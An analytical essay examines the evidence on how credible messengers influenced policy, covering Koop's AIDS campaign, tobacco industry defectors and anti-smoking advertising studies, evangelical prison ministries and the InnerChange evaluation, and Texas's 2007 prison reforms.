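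Singer, Rogers and Glassman (1991), in *Public Opinion About AIDS*, looked at a longer period, comparing a Gallup survey taken just before the CDC's wider information campaign began in October 1987 with one taken several months after it ended. Knowledge had improved, but mostly in line with trends that began before the campaign and continued after it, so they concluded that the campaign had a minimal effect on public knowledge. Both findings can be right, because the gains of summer 1988 could have been part of an improvement already under way.

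As with smoking, though, progress might have slowed without the campaign. The study also cannot measure the effect of Koop's 1986 report, which came out a year before the first survey and may have contributed to the earlier trend. Still, the study is good reason not to credit the mailing with everything people learned in 1988. The campaign's broadcasts also had an obvious weakness. GAO's *AIDS Education* reports that the networks showed 59 per cent of their AIDS announcements between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. during the winter of 1987–88.

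Attitudes changed more than the answers to the two knowledge questions did, although over a longer time. Woods, Davis and Westover report in *America Responds To AIDS* that the share of people willing to work alongside someone with AIDS rose from 38 per cent in July 1987 to 62 per cent in July 1990. That comparison has no control group either, and three years of news coverage may have contributed to the change.

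### The forecast of 270,000 cases

Koop's report repeated a government forecast that the country would have had 270,000 cases of AIDS by the end of 1991. The actual total was 206,000, according to the National Library of Medicine. The difference does not measure how effective Koop's education campaign was, though the library says it does.

The forecast was for cases diagnosed by the end of 1991 (Los Angeles Times, 1986), but the lower figure, from CDC's *The Second 100,000 Cases of Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome*, counts only cases that health departments had reported by then. Karon, Buehler and colleagues (1992) estimated in *Projections of the Number of Persons Diagnosed with AIDS* that a quarter of cases took more than a year to reach the CDC and that 15 per cent never did. The forecasters had also expected 55,000 further cases that doctors would misdiagnose or fail to report, according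 to the Los Angeles Times' *When Will We Take AIDS Seriously?*. Adding up Karon and colleagues' yearly estimates allows a fairer comparison.

| Cases to the end of 1991 | Forecast in 1986 | Later figure | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library's comparison | 270,000 | 206,000 | 24% |
| Diagnosed cases, leaving out those never reported | 270,000 | about 237,000 | 12% |
| All diagnosed cases | 325,000 | 280,000 | 14% |

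About half of the apparent success therefore comes from slow paperwork. The CDC also widened its definition of AIDS in 1987, which raised the later counts, so the forecast was further off than the last two rows suggest. The total depends a good deal on the definition used. *AIDS cases and deaths, by year and age group*, a table that includes cases reported up to 1999, adds up to about 261,000 for the same years.

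Even the remaining shortfall is unlikely to be Koop's work, because AIDS takes years to develop and most people diagnosed by 1991 had caught the virus before Koop's report appeared. Without treatment, fewer than 5 per cent of infected adults developed AIDS within two years, and about 20 to 25 per cent within six. The report came out only a little over five years before the end of 1991, and the mailing only three and a half. To prevent 33,000 diagnoses by then, the report would have had to prevent more than 130,000 infections almost as soon as it appeared.

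The shortfall has better explanations. Doctors began treating HIV patients with the drug zidovudine in 1987, which delayed the onset of AIDS in some of them. Officials had probably also overestimated the epidemic. Koop's report put the number of infected Americans at 1.5 million in 1986, but the later official estimate for 1989 was about 1 million. Koop's advice may still have prevented many infections, but the 1991 case counts are not good evidence that it did.

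### The argument over testing and quarantine

Koop probably had more influence on the policy debate than on public knowledge, though the evidence for this is less exact. On the day he released his report, reporters asked him about Proposition 64, a California ballot measure that would have pressed state officials to impose compulsory testing and quarantine. He said voters should defeat it. *Surgeon General's Report* (1986), a Los Angeles Times editorial, argued that his words carried particular weight because of his past hostile remarks about homosexuals. He was speaking against his apparent sympathies. Californians rejected the measure two weeks later, but his remark is unlikely to have decided the vote.

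In May 1987 the cabinet met to discuss testing. Koop recalled that he sat where only Reagan could see his face and raised a finger beside his nose whenever he wanted to speak. Reagan called on him eight times, and Koop liked to think that this steered the president towards voluntary, confidential tests. However, Time described him that year as the administration's only dissenter from a plan for widespread testing, which makes it doubtful that he clearly won the argument.

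*Presidential silence, C. Everett Koop, and the surgeon general's report on AIDS*, an essay on political rhetoric, treats the report as a turning point that made Reagan's silence look like a failure of leadership. The National Library of Medicine notes that calls for quarantine and mandatory testing had become less common by April 1988. The brochure did not reach homes until late May, so it cannot explain that change. More plausible causes are Koop's report and speeches, the growing evidence that casual contact did not spread the virus, and the gay organisations that were making the same case as Koop.

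His influence still had limits. In October 1987 Jesse Helms showed the Senate safe-sex comic books from Gay Men's Health Crisis, a New York organisation that Koop's report had listed as a source of information. The Senate then voted 94 to 2 to ban sexually explicit material from AIDS education. Two months later Congress ordered the national mailing, in which Koop wrote frankly about anal intercourse and condoms. Legislators seem to have accepted a frankness from the surgeon general that they would not accept from a gay organisation, so his credibility gave less protection to the groups he had consulted.

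## Tobacco heirs, cigarette models and other industry defectors

In July 1986, the White House stopped Koop from testifying for a ban on tobacco advertising. That same month, Patrick Reynolds, who as a private citizen needed no official's permission, argued for the ban before a House subcommittee. Reynolds was an aspiring actor and a grandson of R. J. Reynolds, who founded the company that made Camel and Winston cigarettes. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Urged to Prohibit All Cigarette Ads* reports that he called cigarette advertising "the single biggest lie perpetrated on the American people" and said that his father had died of emphysema after years of heavy smoking.

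Doctors supported the same bill and knew far more about emphysema, but a defector can offer a campaign two things that a doctor usually cannot: a famous name or face, and first-hand testimony about how a company sold its product. Fame gives reporters a reason to return to a story they have already covered. Testimony is useful when the company denies, for example, that it advertises to teenagers. Reynolds had the name but little inside knowledge. The models in cigarette advertisements had seen some of the marketing, but only as people hired to pose.

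### Patrick Reynolds

Reynolds had sold his inherited tobacco stock, worth about $2.5 million, in 1979. No member of his family had held a significant post in the company for 50 years, according to *Tobacco Road*, a 1992 profile in the Los Angeles Times. Anyone could have quoted the statistics in his lectures, which came from the government and health charities, but his surname drew attention to them. He later said that he had hoped people would listen but "didn't expect to be on Dan Rather that night", meaning the CBS evening news.

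Congress rejected the advertising ban despite the publicity. Reynolds gave up acting to campaign full time, and in 1988 he joined the fight over Proposition 99, which proposed to raise California's cigarette tax from 10 cents to 35 cents a packet. The Los Angeles Times' *Reynolds Scion Taking Role in Prop. 99’s Anti-Tobacco Drive* reported that the tobacco industry had a $10 million advertising budget, more than ten times what the doctors behind the measure could spend, and that support in the California Poll had fallen from 72 per cent in July to 51 per cent. The sponsors turned to cheap events that might get on the news. Reynolds endorsed the measure at press conferences at both ends of the state and promised to donate his only two shares in the company, which a brother had given him as a joke.

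Free coverage helps most when a campaign can't afford advertising. Voters approved the tax, but the published polls came before Reynolds's press conferences, so they can't show whether he changed anyone's mind. A second poll that week already showed the measure ahead by 58 to 36 per cent.

His relatives were less hostile than one might expect. One half-brother worried that the publicity would lower the stock price, and another worried that their father and grandfather would "spin in their graves", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fighting the Giant*. His brother Michael disagreed with him but told the press that he was sincere. That statement was useful to the campaign because Michael had no wish to help it.

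The industry's replies were mostly about Reynolds himself. A spokesman for the campaign against Proposition 99 pointed out that he had not given back any of his inheritance. In 1992 a spokeswoman for R. J. Reynolds said the company regarded him as "any other member of the anti-smoking industry", though she conceded he probably got more attention than the others. By then he was charging between $1,500 and $10,000 for a lecture.

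The charge of profiting has some force, since by the early 1990s Reynolds was earning his living from lectures against smoking. But he said he had spent about half his inheritance on the campaign, and he could afford a secretary only on Friday afternoons. His fees also did not affect whether the cancer statistics were right.

Scotty Baesler, a Kentucky congressman who had debated Reynolds on television, gave the newspaper a better objection. He said tobacco farmers depended on the crop, and losing it would cause hardship that Reynolds might not understand. The Reynolds name mattered to journalists, but it gave an heir from Beverly Hills no credibility with growers, who were also among his opponents.

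### David Goerlitz, the Winston man

For about six years in the 1980s, David Goerlitz posed as a rescue worker on mountainsides in advertisements for Winston, an R. J. Reynolds brand, for a base fee of $75,000 to $100,000 a year. Cigarette companies maintained that they did not aim their advertising at young people, but Goerlitz said the people running the campaign had told the models that they did. In *Model says machismo comes from speaking out not lighting up*, published in The Christian Science Monitor in December 1988, he said the campaign presented the men as college friends because that appealed to 16- and 17-year-olds, and used a magazine photographer hired to make the models look younger.

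Goerlitz's contract barred him from criticizing cigarettes, and even from appearing in toothpaste commercials, for two years after the work ended. He began to change his mind after visiting his brother in a cancer ward in the summer of 1988. The contract expired that October, and he gave up smoking in November and went public. The following April he appeared in Washington to support three senators' anti-smoking bills and said the image in his advertisements "was a big lie", the Los Angeles Times reported. In testimony to Congress that year, quoted in SourceWatch's *David Goerlitz*, he said he had helped the company push nicotine on young people.

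His evidence was limited because a model knows what an advertising agency tells him but does not attend the meetings where a company sets its strategy. Alan Blum of Doctors Ought to Care also thought the models' much-debated true ages were irrelevant, because anyone could see that they looked younger than 25.

The most damaging remark Goerlitz attributed to the industry is also the hardest to check. He often said that when he asked why none of the company or agency staff smoked, one of them replied that they reserved the right for "the young, the poor, the Blacks, and the stupid". The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, an archive at the University of Alabama, repeats the story as he told it. The remark does not appear in the Monitor's two long profiles of 1988 and 1989, although the first deals at length with the targeting of young people. The reporter may have left it out, but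 Goerlitz's memory was not always reliable. He later said he had a stroke in 1988, during the filming of *Witness*, which came out in 1985. An internal company memo containing the same words would have been much stronger evidence.

His fame did not guarantee coverage either. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Rider on the Antismoking Circuit* (1989), local papers often wrote about his school visits, but big magazines that depended on tobacco advertising held back. *Newsweek* had sent three reporters, who interviewed him for more than six hours in all, but had not yet printed a story. At a high school in New York State, he spoke over the noise of lunch, and the Monitor's reporter could not tell how much the pupils took in. As he left, a boy from the smoking area told him, "I'm quitting because of you," though the reporter thought the boy might have been joking.

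### Models who fell ill, and a lobbyist

Wayne McLaren, one of several dozen men who posed as the Marlboro Man, appeared in print advertisements in 1975 and spoke out after he developed lung cancer. Connolly, a Massachusetts health official, invited him to address Boston schoolchildren and a committee of the state legislature, and a month later took him to the annual meeting of Philip Morris, which made Marlboro (Connolly 1992). McLaren, who died that summer, asked the shareholders at the meeting to limit the company's advertising, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lung Cancer Ends the Life of Former 'Marlboro Man'*.

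Philip Morris responded that it had no record of employing McLaren, and at first denied that he had ever appeared in Marlboro advertising. According to Snopes, a spokesperson later conceded that his picture had been part of a shop display for Marlboro playing cards. A defector's authority depends on his past connection with a company, and the company usually holds the records. If McLaren's supporters had been unable to produce any evidence of that connection, the debate would have shifted from cancer to his career.

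Two other models told similar stories. Janet Sackman, who had posed for Lucky Strike, lost her larynx to throat cancer. Alan Landers, another Winston model, survived lung cancer and sued R. J. Reynolds, so the company could point to an obvious financial motive. Victor Crawford, a former Maryland state senator who became a tobacco lobbyist, also spoke out after a diagnosis of throat cancer. He could describe how the industry lobbied legislators, which the models had never seen.

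### A former tobacco director in Ethiopia

*Framing, moral foundations and health taxes* (Erku, Yigzaw and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ethiopia passed a strict tobacco law in 2019 and a new cigarette tax in 2020. Campaigners recruited Mr Wondu, a former director at the National Tobacco Enterprise who had left the industry and founded a cancer charity after his son died of the disease. In a televised parliamentary debate, he said he had worked for the tobacco monopoly for 14 years and smoked for 17, and urged members to save a generation. Parliament approved the 2019 law unanimously.

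Erku and colleagues call his recruitment one of the campaign's key strategic moves, but they also give many other reasons for its success. A new government had come to power in 2018 and wanted more tax revenue, and many Ethiopians already disapproved of smoking. Health officials and their allies won over the finance ministry in technical workshops by showing how much money a higher tax would raise. The tax rose from a proposed 5 birr per packet to 8. Most of the people interviewed for the study were on the public health side, so the study may overstate how well the campaign's tactics worked.

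In his quoted remarks, Wondu talked about his own smoking and the country's children, and revealed nothing about how the monopoly did business. His old job gave him standing to contradict the monopoly's representatives, who argued in the same debate that the tax would destroy jobs and encourage smuggling.

### What the advertising studies tested

By the 1990s several American states were paying for anti-smoking advertisements on television, and researchers began to ask which kinds worked. *Evaluation of antismoking advertising campaigns* (Goldman and Glantz, 1998) reviewed 186 focus groups in which more than 1,500 children and adults discussed 118 advertisements. It concluded that the most effective themes were second-hand smoke and the industry's manipulation of its customers, and that messages about long-term damage to health did not work. If so, defectors should be valuable, because manipulation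 is the subject they know best.

Other researchers disputed the conclusion. Focus groups collect opinions from a few people at a time, and participants may be poor judges of what would change their own behaviour. In *Changing Adolescent Smoking Prevalence*, Pechmann describes a stricter test that she ran with Marvin Goldberg and others on nearly 3,000 pupils aged about 12 to 16. Half sorted nearly 200 advertisements into seven themes. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to watch eight advertisements on a single theme, or unrelated ones for comparison, and then asked whether they intended to smoke.

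Advertisements about the industry's tactics taught the pupils something about marketing but did not reduce their intention to smoke. Advertisements on three other themes did reduce it: harm to the smoker's family, the unattractive lives of smokers, and likeable young people refusing a cigarette. Pechmann thinks these worked because they made smoking look socially risky. This is evidence about intentions rather than behaviour, but it is better than the evidence from the focus groups, at least for teenagers. A later review, *Impact of Tobacco Control Interventions on Smoking Initiation, Cessation, and Prevalence*, found it unclear which messages work best and cited research suggesting that young people do respond to messages about industry deception.

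For adults, the best evidence comes from Massachusetts, where interviewers questioned 1,544 people in 1993 and again in 1996, during a $49 million state campaign. Respondents rated the effectiveness of nine television advertisements from 0 to 10, and a separate panel of 15 judges scored how sad, frightening or funny each one was. Smokers who had quit during the campaign, non-smokers and smokers who planned to quit soon gave the highest ratings to the sad and frightening advertisements. All groups thought the funny ones were ineffective. The survey measured opinions of the advertisements and did not show that the sad ones made anyone quit.

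Pechmann and Reibling, in *Anti-smoking advertising campaigns targeting youth*, note that the Massachusetts campaign used testimonials from former employees and supporters of the tobacco industry. But the researchers in these studies classified advertisements by theme or emotion, not by whether the speaker had once worked for a tobacco company. In the Massachusetts survey, the four saddest and most frightening advertisements all showed illness and condemned the industry. A high rating could therefore reflect the suffering, the accusation, the speaker or some mixture of these.

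One of the tested advertisements, "Cowboy", was about a defector. It showed McLaren in his hospital bed while his brother talked about losing him. In early 1999 a research firm showed it and nine other advertisements to about 120 teenagers thought to be at risk of smoking, and it ranked among the top four, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Study Finds Philip Morris’ Anti-Smoking Ads Not Effective* (1999). The teenagers talked about the tubes and the brother's grief. Only those in California, where the state's advertising had attacked the industry for years, also took away a message about manipulation. Most of the teenagers seem to have responded to a dying man with a family, and they might have felt much the same if he had had no connection to the industry.

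There is even some evidence against using people like Goerlitz and McLaren to reach young audiences. Pechmann and Reibling compared several campaigns and found that the more cost-effective ones tended to use speakers who looked younger than 25. Such speakers appeared in 70 per cent of the advertisements in the most successful campaign, designed by researchers in Vermont, compared with 44 per cent in Massachusetts. But the comparison covered only a handful of campaigns, which differed in many other ways.

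None of these studies tested the messenger's effect by changing the speaker and keeping the words the same. To do that, researchers could film a former cigarette model, a doctor and an unknown actor each delivering the same script about how companies recruit young smokers, then show each version to a random share of the audience.

### The second defection

From the start, cynics called Goerlitz an over-the-hill model trying to make money on the other side, so in 1989 he accepted only expenses for his talks, about $100 on the day the Monitor's reporter went with him. He used up his savings, and his wife went out to work. Speaking in schools later brought him what he recalled as "many years of making good money."

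The work declined after the cigarette companies settled with the states in 1998. According to Goerlitz's account in *Former "Winston Man" Speaks Out Against Hypocrisy in Anti-Smoking Movement* (The Rest of the Story, 2009), he had given more than 1,000 talks by the time of the early lawsuits but gave only 250 to 300 in the decade after the settlement. Officials in several states told him that research showed former addicts were ineffective speakers. He concluded that large organisations funded by settlement money no longer needed people like him.

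By 2011 he was harsher. In *David Goerlitz, former Winston Man, attacks the tobacco, anti-smoking AND e-cig industries*, an interview on the blog of the vendor E-Cigarette Direct, he called tobacco control more corrupt than the tobacco companies. He said campaigners had begun to script his speeches and that by 2004 or 2005 he was refusing to read them. In late 2010 he became president of an e-cigarette trade association because he believed the devices were less harmful than smoking and helped people quit. He left after four or five months and accused that industry of greed too. He has since promoted vaping liquids and appeared in *A Billion Lives*, a film in favour of e-cigarettes.

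A sceptic can discount Goerlitz's second defection on the same grounds as the first, because he had lost most of his bookings before he denounced the people who used to book him. It was still awkward for his former allies, who had presented him as an honest insider and were now being criticised by an insider of their own movement. The medical case against smoking was unaffected because it had never depended on him, but his own testimony became easier to challenge. He had given four depositions for lawsuits against the tobacco companies, and he now said that in them he had been "parrotting" what campaigners taught him.

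In 2011, when Goerlitz had no wish to help the anti-smoking movement, he still repeated one part of his story, that the Winston campaign had set out to make smoking appeal to young new smokers. That makes the claim more believable than it was in 1988, when the movement wanted to hear it and applauded him.

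## Evangelical prison ministries and the first conservative reform laws

Charles Colson and Pat Nolan knew prisons from having been inmates, and both had worked in Republican politics before they were convicted. When they asked conservative legislators to treat prisoners better, they were often talking to people who already trusted them. Goerlitz and the other cigarette models also had some inside knowledge of the tobacco industry, but they had no standing with the politicians who regulated it.

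### From the White House to prison

Colson was a White House lawyer known as Richard Nixon's "hatchet man". In 1973, as he came under growing pressure over Watergate, a friend read to him from C. S. Lewis's *Mere Christianity*, and he became a committed Christian. He later pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice although he knew it meant prison, according to *I Was in Prison and You Visited Me*, an admiring account by Nolan and Stirling (2024). After serving his sentence, Colson founded Prison Fellowship in 1976. He gave $77,000 of its $85,000 first-year budget himself, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Prison Fellowship*.

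Colson began by persuading the director of federal prisons to let small groups of inmates travel to Washington for Bible study, so they could go back and lead their own groups. A warden in Wisconsin refused to let anyone travel and challenged Prison Fellowship to hold its course inside his prison. The course went well, and the ministry began holding courses in other prisons. This required far more volunteers, whom Colson recruited through speeches and his best-selling memoir, *Born Again*. By 2002 the ministry claimed more than 300,000 volunteers and said about 200,000 prisoners a month attended its classes.

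Visiting prisons drew Colson into politics. At Walla Walla, in Washington State, officials had responded to the fatal stabbing of a guard by locking prisoners four to a cell for more than a hundred days, and guards had beaten them. A prisoner asked Colson to tell the outside world. The next day Colson told state legislators at a prayer breakfast that he favoured punishment, "but not a punishment that makes a person worse", and he agreed to help them reform the system. He later said that prisoners would doubt the ministry's sincerity if it preached to them and ignored their living conditions. In 1983 Prison Fellowship set up a separate policy arm, Justice Fellowship.

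### Pat Nolan

Justice Fellowship was languishing when Nolan took it over in 1996. He had led the Republicans in the California State Assembly and helped pass some of the country's harshest sentencing laws. "I was very much the 'We need more prisons' type," he told Dagan and Teles (2012) in *The Conservative War on Prisons*. In 1993 prosecutors charged him with corruption after an FBI sting involving a fake shrimp-processing business. He maintained his innocence but pleaded guilty to one count to avoid the risk of a longer sentence, and spent 29 months in custody. Colson wrote to him there and offered him the job.

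Nolan is a convert. Liberals complained that Rob Portman, who has a gay son, noticed an injustice only when it affected his own family, and a similar complaint could be made about Nolan. But Nolan's earlier record helped him with conservatives, who could not suppose that he had always sympathised with criminals. Julie Stewart of Families Against Mandatory Minimums, which campaigned for shorter sentences, called him "the most important person to make any of this happen".

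### A theology that conservatives could use

Prison Fellowship's case for reform starts from the belief that God forgives everyone who repents. In The Christian Post's *Why criminal justice reform needs Christians’ voice* (2026), Heather Rice-Minus, who now runs the ministry, argues that all Christians have received a second chance and should want one for people leaving prison. The ministry also teaches that God made prisoners in his image, so they keep their dignity whatever they have done.

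Daniel Van Ness, a lawyer Colson had recruited from a legal aid office in Chicago, argued in *Crime and Its Victims* (1986) that courts treat a crime as a dispute between the state and the accused and leave out the person harmed. He wanted victims to have a voice in the proceedings and offenders to make amends to them, an approach now known as restorative justice.

A conservative could hold criminals, rather than poverty or society, fully responsible for crime, take the victim's side, and still conclude that prisons were doing their job badly.

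Tony Perkins, the president of the conservative Family Research Council and a former prison guard, told Dagan and Teles that churches active in prisons "begin the process of rehumanizing the criminal". He compared this to what the anti-abortion movement had done for the unborn. His claim is plausible, but people who volunteer to visit prisoners probably already have some sympathy for them.

### The volunteers as a constituency

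Nolan and Stirling describe how the volunteers became a political force. In 1996 Senator Harry Reid, a Democrat, proposed removing legal protections for prisoners' religious practice. Justice Fellowship arranged a press conference at which the liberal Edward Kennedy and the conservative John Ashcroft joined hands, and Prison Fellowship asked its volunteers, donors and churches to write to Congress. Staff delivered piles of letters to every congressional office, and Reid dropped the proposal. Nolan and Stirling say dozens of members of both parties then began supporting the ministry, though Nolan was describing his own campaign.

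The letters came from churchgoers. Many had spent time with criminals and few could be called soft on crime, so Republicans could side with them without appearing to side with liberals. The issue also suited Republicans because the writers were asking for Bible study, not shorter sentences. The following year the Supreme Court struck down most of a federal law on prisoners' religious freedom, and Congress passed a revised one in 2000. According to Dagan and Teles, Colson had already taught evangelicals to feel compassion for prisoners, but the idea that wardens were keeping inmates from God gave them a reason to distrust the system itself.

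### The Prison Rape Elimination Act of 2003

Nolan's next campaign began with Michael Horowitz, a veteran of the Reagan administration who wanted a cause that would show conservatives were compassionate. Human Rights Watch had gathered evidence that prisoners were being raped on a large scale and that many wardens ignored it. Horowitz drafted a bill and negotiated with the Justice Department and state prison officials, who were sceptical, while Nolan lobbied Congress.

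Evangelical groups supported the bill at once. A Southern Baptist official argued that prisoners keep their basic human rights. Dagan and Teles also suggest, less flatteringly, that people who thought homosexuality immoral were easily persuaded that the state should not tolerate homosexual rape. The leading Senate supporters were Kennedy and Jeff Sessions, a very conservative former prosecutor from Alabama.

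Both houses passed the bill unanimously. It included penalties for states that lagged behind and measures to shame wardens who resisted. Nolan sat on the seven-member national commission that followed. The Justice Department later estimated that more than 209,000 prisoners suffered sexual abuse in 2008, five years after the law passed.

The bill passed unanimously, so no single vote decided the outcome. If the ministries made a difference, they did so before the vote, by making it politically safe for conservatives to sponsor a bill on behalf of prisoners.

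### The Second Chance Act of 2008

Helping people after their release was a harder cause, because it meant spending public money on people who had committed crimes. The Second Chance Act funded "reentry" programmes, which help former prisoners adjust to life at home and stay out of trouble. Portman was its Republican champion in the House, years before he changed his mind about same-sex marriage. President George W. Bush supported the plan in his 2004 State of the Union speech. Nolan says Prison Fellowship and Portman's office had lobbied for this.

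The bill took several more years and at least one concession. Liberals and conservatives agreed to leave out any mention of funding for religious reentry programmes, even though a religious ministry was among the bill's main backers. Dagan and Teles think conservatives trusted Nolan on this bill because the two earlier campaigns had shown them that the deals he brokered would respect their principles. They therefore trusted him for his decade-long record as well as for his party and faith.

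Neither law shortened prison sentences. Conservatives had agreed that the state should protect prisoners from rape and help them after release, but this did not mean they thought it imprisoned too many people. Later laws, such as the First Step Act of 2018, reduced sentences for some federal prisoners.

### Testing the Texas programme

Texas gave the ministry a chance to test its belief that faith changes prisoners. In April 1997, with the support of then-governor Bush, Prison Fellowship opened the InnerChange Freedom Initiative in a prison near Houston. Prisoners of any religion or none could volunteer. Those who joined spent 16 to 24 months on Bible classes, work, education and meetings with a Christian mentor, then received 6 to 12 months of support after release. The state paid for guards and food, and the ministry paid for the staff and teaching materials.

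Prison Fellowship also paid for an evaluation by Johnson and Larson (2002), *The InnerChange Freedom Initiative*. They had planned to assign applicants to the programme at random, but too few prisoners were eligible, so they compared the first 177 participants with 1,754 released prisoners who met the entry criteria but had not taken part, and were similar in race, age, type of offence and assessed risk. A state agency supplied the figures on rearrest and reimprisonment.

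| Group | Number of men | Rearrested within two years | Reimprisoned within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 75 | 17.3% | 8.0% |
| Participants who did not graduate | 102 | 50.0% | 36.3% |
| All participants | 177 | 36.2% | 24.3% |
| Matched comparison group | 1,754 | 35.0% | 20.3% |
| Volunteered but did not enter | 560 | 29.3% | 19.1% |

Graduates did much better than the comparison group, but participants as a whole did slightly worse, by a margin small enough to be due to chance. With only 177 men, the results are compatible with anything from a fall in reimprisonment of about three percentage points to a rise of about eleven.

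The graduates looked so good because the requirements for graduating excluded any man who went straight back to prison. To graduate, a man had to finish the prison course and about six months of support after release, and to have held a job and been active in a church for the previous three months.

Suppose that the programme had no effect, and that 36 of the 177 men who took part (20.3 per cent) would have returned to prison anyway. If only 6 of those 36 graduated first, the reimprisonment rate would be 8 per cent among graduates and 29 per cent among the 102 non-graduates. Anyone who looked only at the graduates would wrongly conclude that the programme had cut reimprisonment by 60 per cent.

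### The argument over the results

Prison Fellowship released the study at a White House event in 2003, and Johnson called the results "incredibly positive" in Christianity Today's *Study Lauds Prisoner Program* (2003). Mark Kleiman, a public policy professor, replied in Slate's *Faith-Based Fudging* (2003) that the programme had not worked. Anne Piehl, a Harvard professor who had reviewed the study before publication, told Kleiman that the focus on graduates was "cooking the books".

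Johnson and Larson stated plainly that taking part in the programme was not related to lower reoffending, though they listed the graduates' figures first. They also had a serious argument for looking at graduates separately. Half of the 102 non-graduates had left because the state released them early, not because they quit or were expelled. Many of them were released because the parole board was under pressure to control prison numbers. If anything, a parole board should pick safer prisoners for early release, yet 47 per cent of these men were back in prison within two years. To answer the objection about jobs and churches, Johnson and Larson also ignored the first six months after release, and the graduates still did far better than the non-graduates.

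These checks don't solve the problem. A man who has kept a job for three months is more likely to do well over the next eighteen, whether or not the programme helped him keep it. The men released early also did more than twice as badly as similar men who had never entered the programme, so they are a strange baseline for judging the graduates. Kleiman pointed out that if the programme had helped its graduates and had not harmed the others, the whole group should have done better than the comparison group.

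Prison Fellowship replied in BreakPoint's *A Clean Slate?* that nobody would judge a literacy course by the people who left before they learned to read. Researchers can reasonably ask whether finishing the programme helps, but to find out, they would have to compare its graduates with men outside it who would have been just as likely to finish. A governor deciding whether to adopt the programme also needs to know what happens to everyone who enters it.

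The Texas study was small and covered the programme's troubled first years, so it does not prove that the approach can't work. *Estimating the Benefits of a Faith-Based Correctional Program* (Duwe and Johnson, 2013) reports that a later evaluation found lower reoffending in Minnesota's version. In Iowa, a federal judge ordered the state to shut its programme down because public money was supporting religion. An appeals court largely agreed but cancelled most of the repayment he had ordered.

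Supporters still quote the figures for graduates. Nolan and Stirling did so in 2024 without mentioning the result for all participants. In 2026 Rice-Minus cited a reoffending rate of 5.6 per cent for the successor programme in Texas, 53.8 per cent lower than the rate among similar people. That implies a comparison rate of about 12 per cent. She did not say whether the figure covered everyone who enrolled.

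### Whom the ministries would speak for

Colson mostly argued for alternatives to prison for non-violent offenders. In *Justice Fellowship Remembers Chuck Colson*, Sanders (2012) says Colson's conservative credentials helped him win over legislators for reforms that had looked liberal. Nolan's principles, in IPPR's *Criminal justice reform* (2013), included keeping expensive prison space for dangerous offenders and punishing parole violations immediately. Nolan and Stirling reject the abolition of prisons and complain that abolitionists have taken over the term "restorative justice".

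The ministry's compassion extended beyond people convicted of minor crimes. InnerChange excluded sex offenders but accepted some violent offenders, including a murderer who was reconciled with his victim's mother. Justice Fellowship also supported restoring the vote to people with felony convictions. But a ministry that wanted to save the souls of violent men did not necessarily want to release them sooner, and its credibility with Republicans was of limited use to campaigners seeking earlier release for these men.

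Prison Fellowship still concentrates on what happens after prison. In November 2025 it sent more than 35 people, 18 of them former prisoners, to lobby for the Safer Supervision Act (Prison Fellowship, 2025). The bill would make federal courts consider whether each offender needs supervision after release, instead of imposing it automatically. Twelve of the fifteen sponsors the ministry listed were Republicans. The ministry also campaigns against legal restrictions on people with criminal records. It says there are nearly 44,000, many of them on jobs and housing (Prison Fellowship, 2026). Rice-Minus has gone somewhat further, writing that fines can unfairly target the poor and that "communities of color face harsher sentencing".

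The Senate has repeatedly passed resolutions for Second Chance Month, Prison Fellowship's annual campaign, and in 2026 it passed one marking the ministry's fiftieth anniversary, according to Christianity Daily's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Resolution Marking 50 Years of Prison Fellowship* (2026). Senators risk very little by supporting such resolutions, so a vote on the supervision bill would be a better test of the ministry's influence.

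## Right on Crime and vouching within the conservative movement

In 2007 Republicans in Texas took on the size of the prison population, which Colson and Nolan's federal laws had not addressed. They talked more about money than about redemption.

### Texas in 2007

In 2005 Tom Craddick, the Republican speaker of the Texas House, chose Jerry Madden to chair its corrections committee. Madden was a conservative who knew little about prisons, and he recalled his orders as "Don't build new prisons. They cost too much." His counterpart in the Senate was John Whitmire, a Democrat who had helped steer the state's prison-building in the 1990s. According to Dagan and Teles, the two soon agreed that too many people were failing probation (supervision in the community instead of prison) and that too many released prisoners were coming back. The legislature passed their bill to let officers concentrate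 on the riskiest probationers, but Governor Rick Perry vetoed it after prosecutors objected.

In January 2007 state budget analysts predicted that Texas would need about 17,000 more prison beds by 2012, at a cost of at least $2 billion. The prison agency asked for $523 million straight away. These figures come from *Justice Reinvestment in Texas* (2009), an assessment by the Council of State Governments Justice Center, the bipartisan body that advised Madden and Whitmire. Campaigners usually give the agency's request as $527 million, and the Texas Public Policy Foundation (2007), a conservative think tank in Austin, put the building cost at $1.6 billion.

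The Justice Center found that much of the prison growth had causes that legislators could change. The number of probationers sent to prison had risen by 18 per cent since 1997, although fewer people were on probation. Legislators had cut treatment programmes in 2003, and more than 2,000 people were waiting for a place. The parole board, which decides on early release, was also freeing fewer low-risk prisoners than its own guidelines recommended. If it had followed them, it would have released another 2,252 people in 2005.

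Madden and Whitmire proposed to spend $241 million on addiction treatment, halfway houses and lockups where people who broke the rules of probation or parole could spend weeks instead of years. They met Perry shortly before the session opened, and this time he agreed. As a fallback, legislators also agreed to borrow a quarter of a billion dollars for three new prisons if voters and the state budget board approved, according to Grits for Breakfast (2007), a Texas blog on criminal justice.

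Texas was expecting a large budget surplus that year, so it could have afforded the prisons. State law limited overcrowding, and the prison agency could exceed the limit only with approval from the governor and the attorney general. Leaders therefore had to choose openly between building prisons and diverting people from them.

### Checking the campaign's claims

The Texas prison population grew by only 529 in the two years to December 2008, compared with a forecast of 5,141. The Justice Center gave much of the credit to the new treatment places and lockups, but many did not exist yet. In January 2009 only 22 per cent of the planned lockup beds were open, partly because few contractors bid for the work and neighbours objected to treatment centres. Meanwhile, the parole board had raised its approval rate from 26 to 31 per cent, and the number of parolees returned to prison had fallen by a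 quarter. So some of the early success probably came from officials using powers they already had.

Right on Crime, the campaign that the Texas think tank later founded, says that Texas closed 11 prisons, saved $4 billion and cut crime to its lowest level since the 1960s. The number of closures is right: The Texas Tribune's *As the Texas prison population shrinks* (2020) counted ten in a decade, including two planned just before the pandemic, and another prison closed that December. The Texas Tribune reported that by then the pandemic had slowed the courts and halted transfers from county jails, and the state prison agency was short of more than 5,500 officers. The reforms were therefore not the only reason for the last closure.

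The claimed saving of $4 billion is harder to accept. The forecast building cost was $2 billion, so the claim must include years of running costs for prisons that were never built. The Justice Center put the savings for the first two years at $443.9 million, after subtracting the cost of the new programmes.

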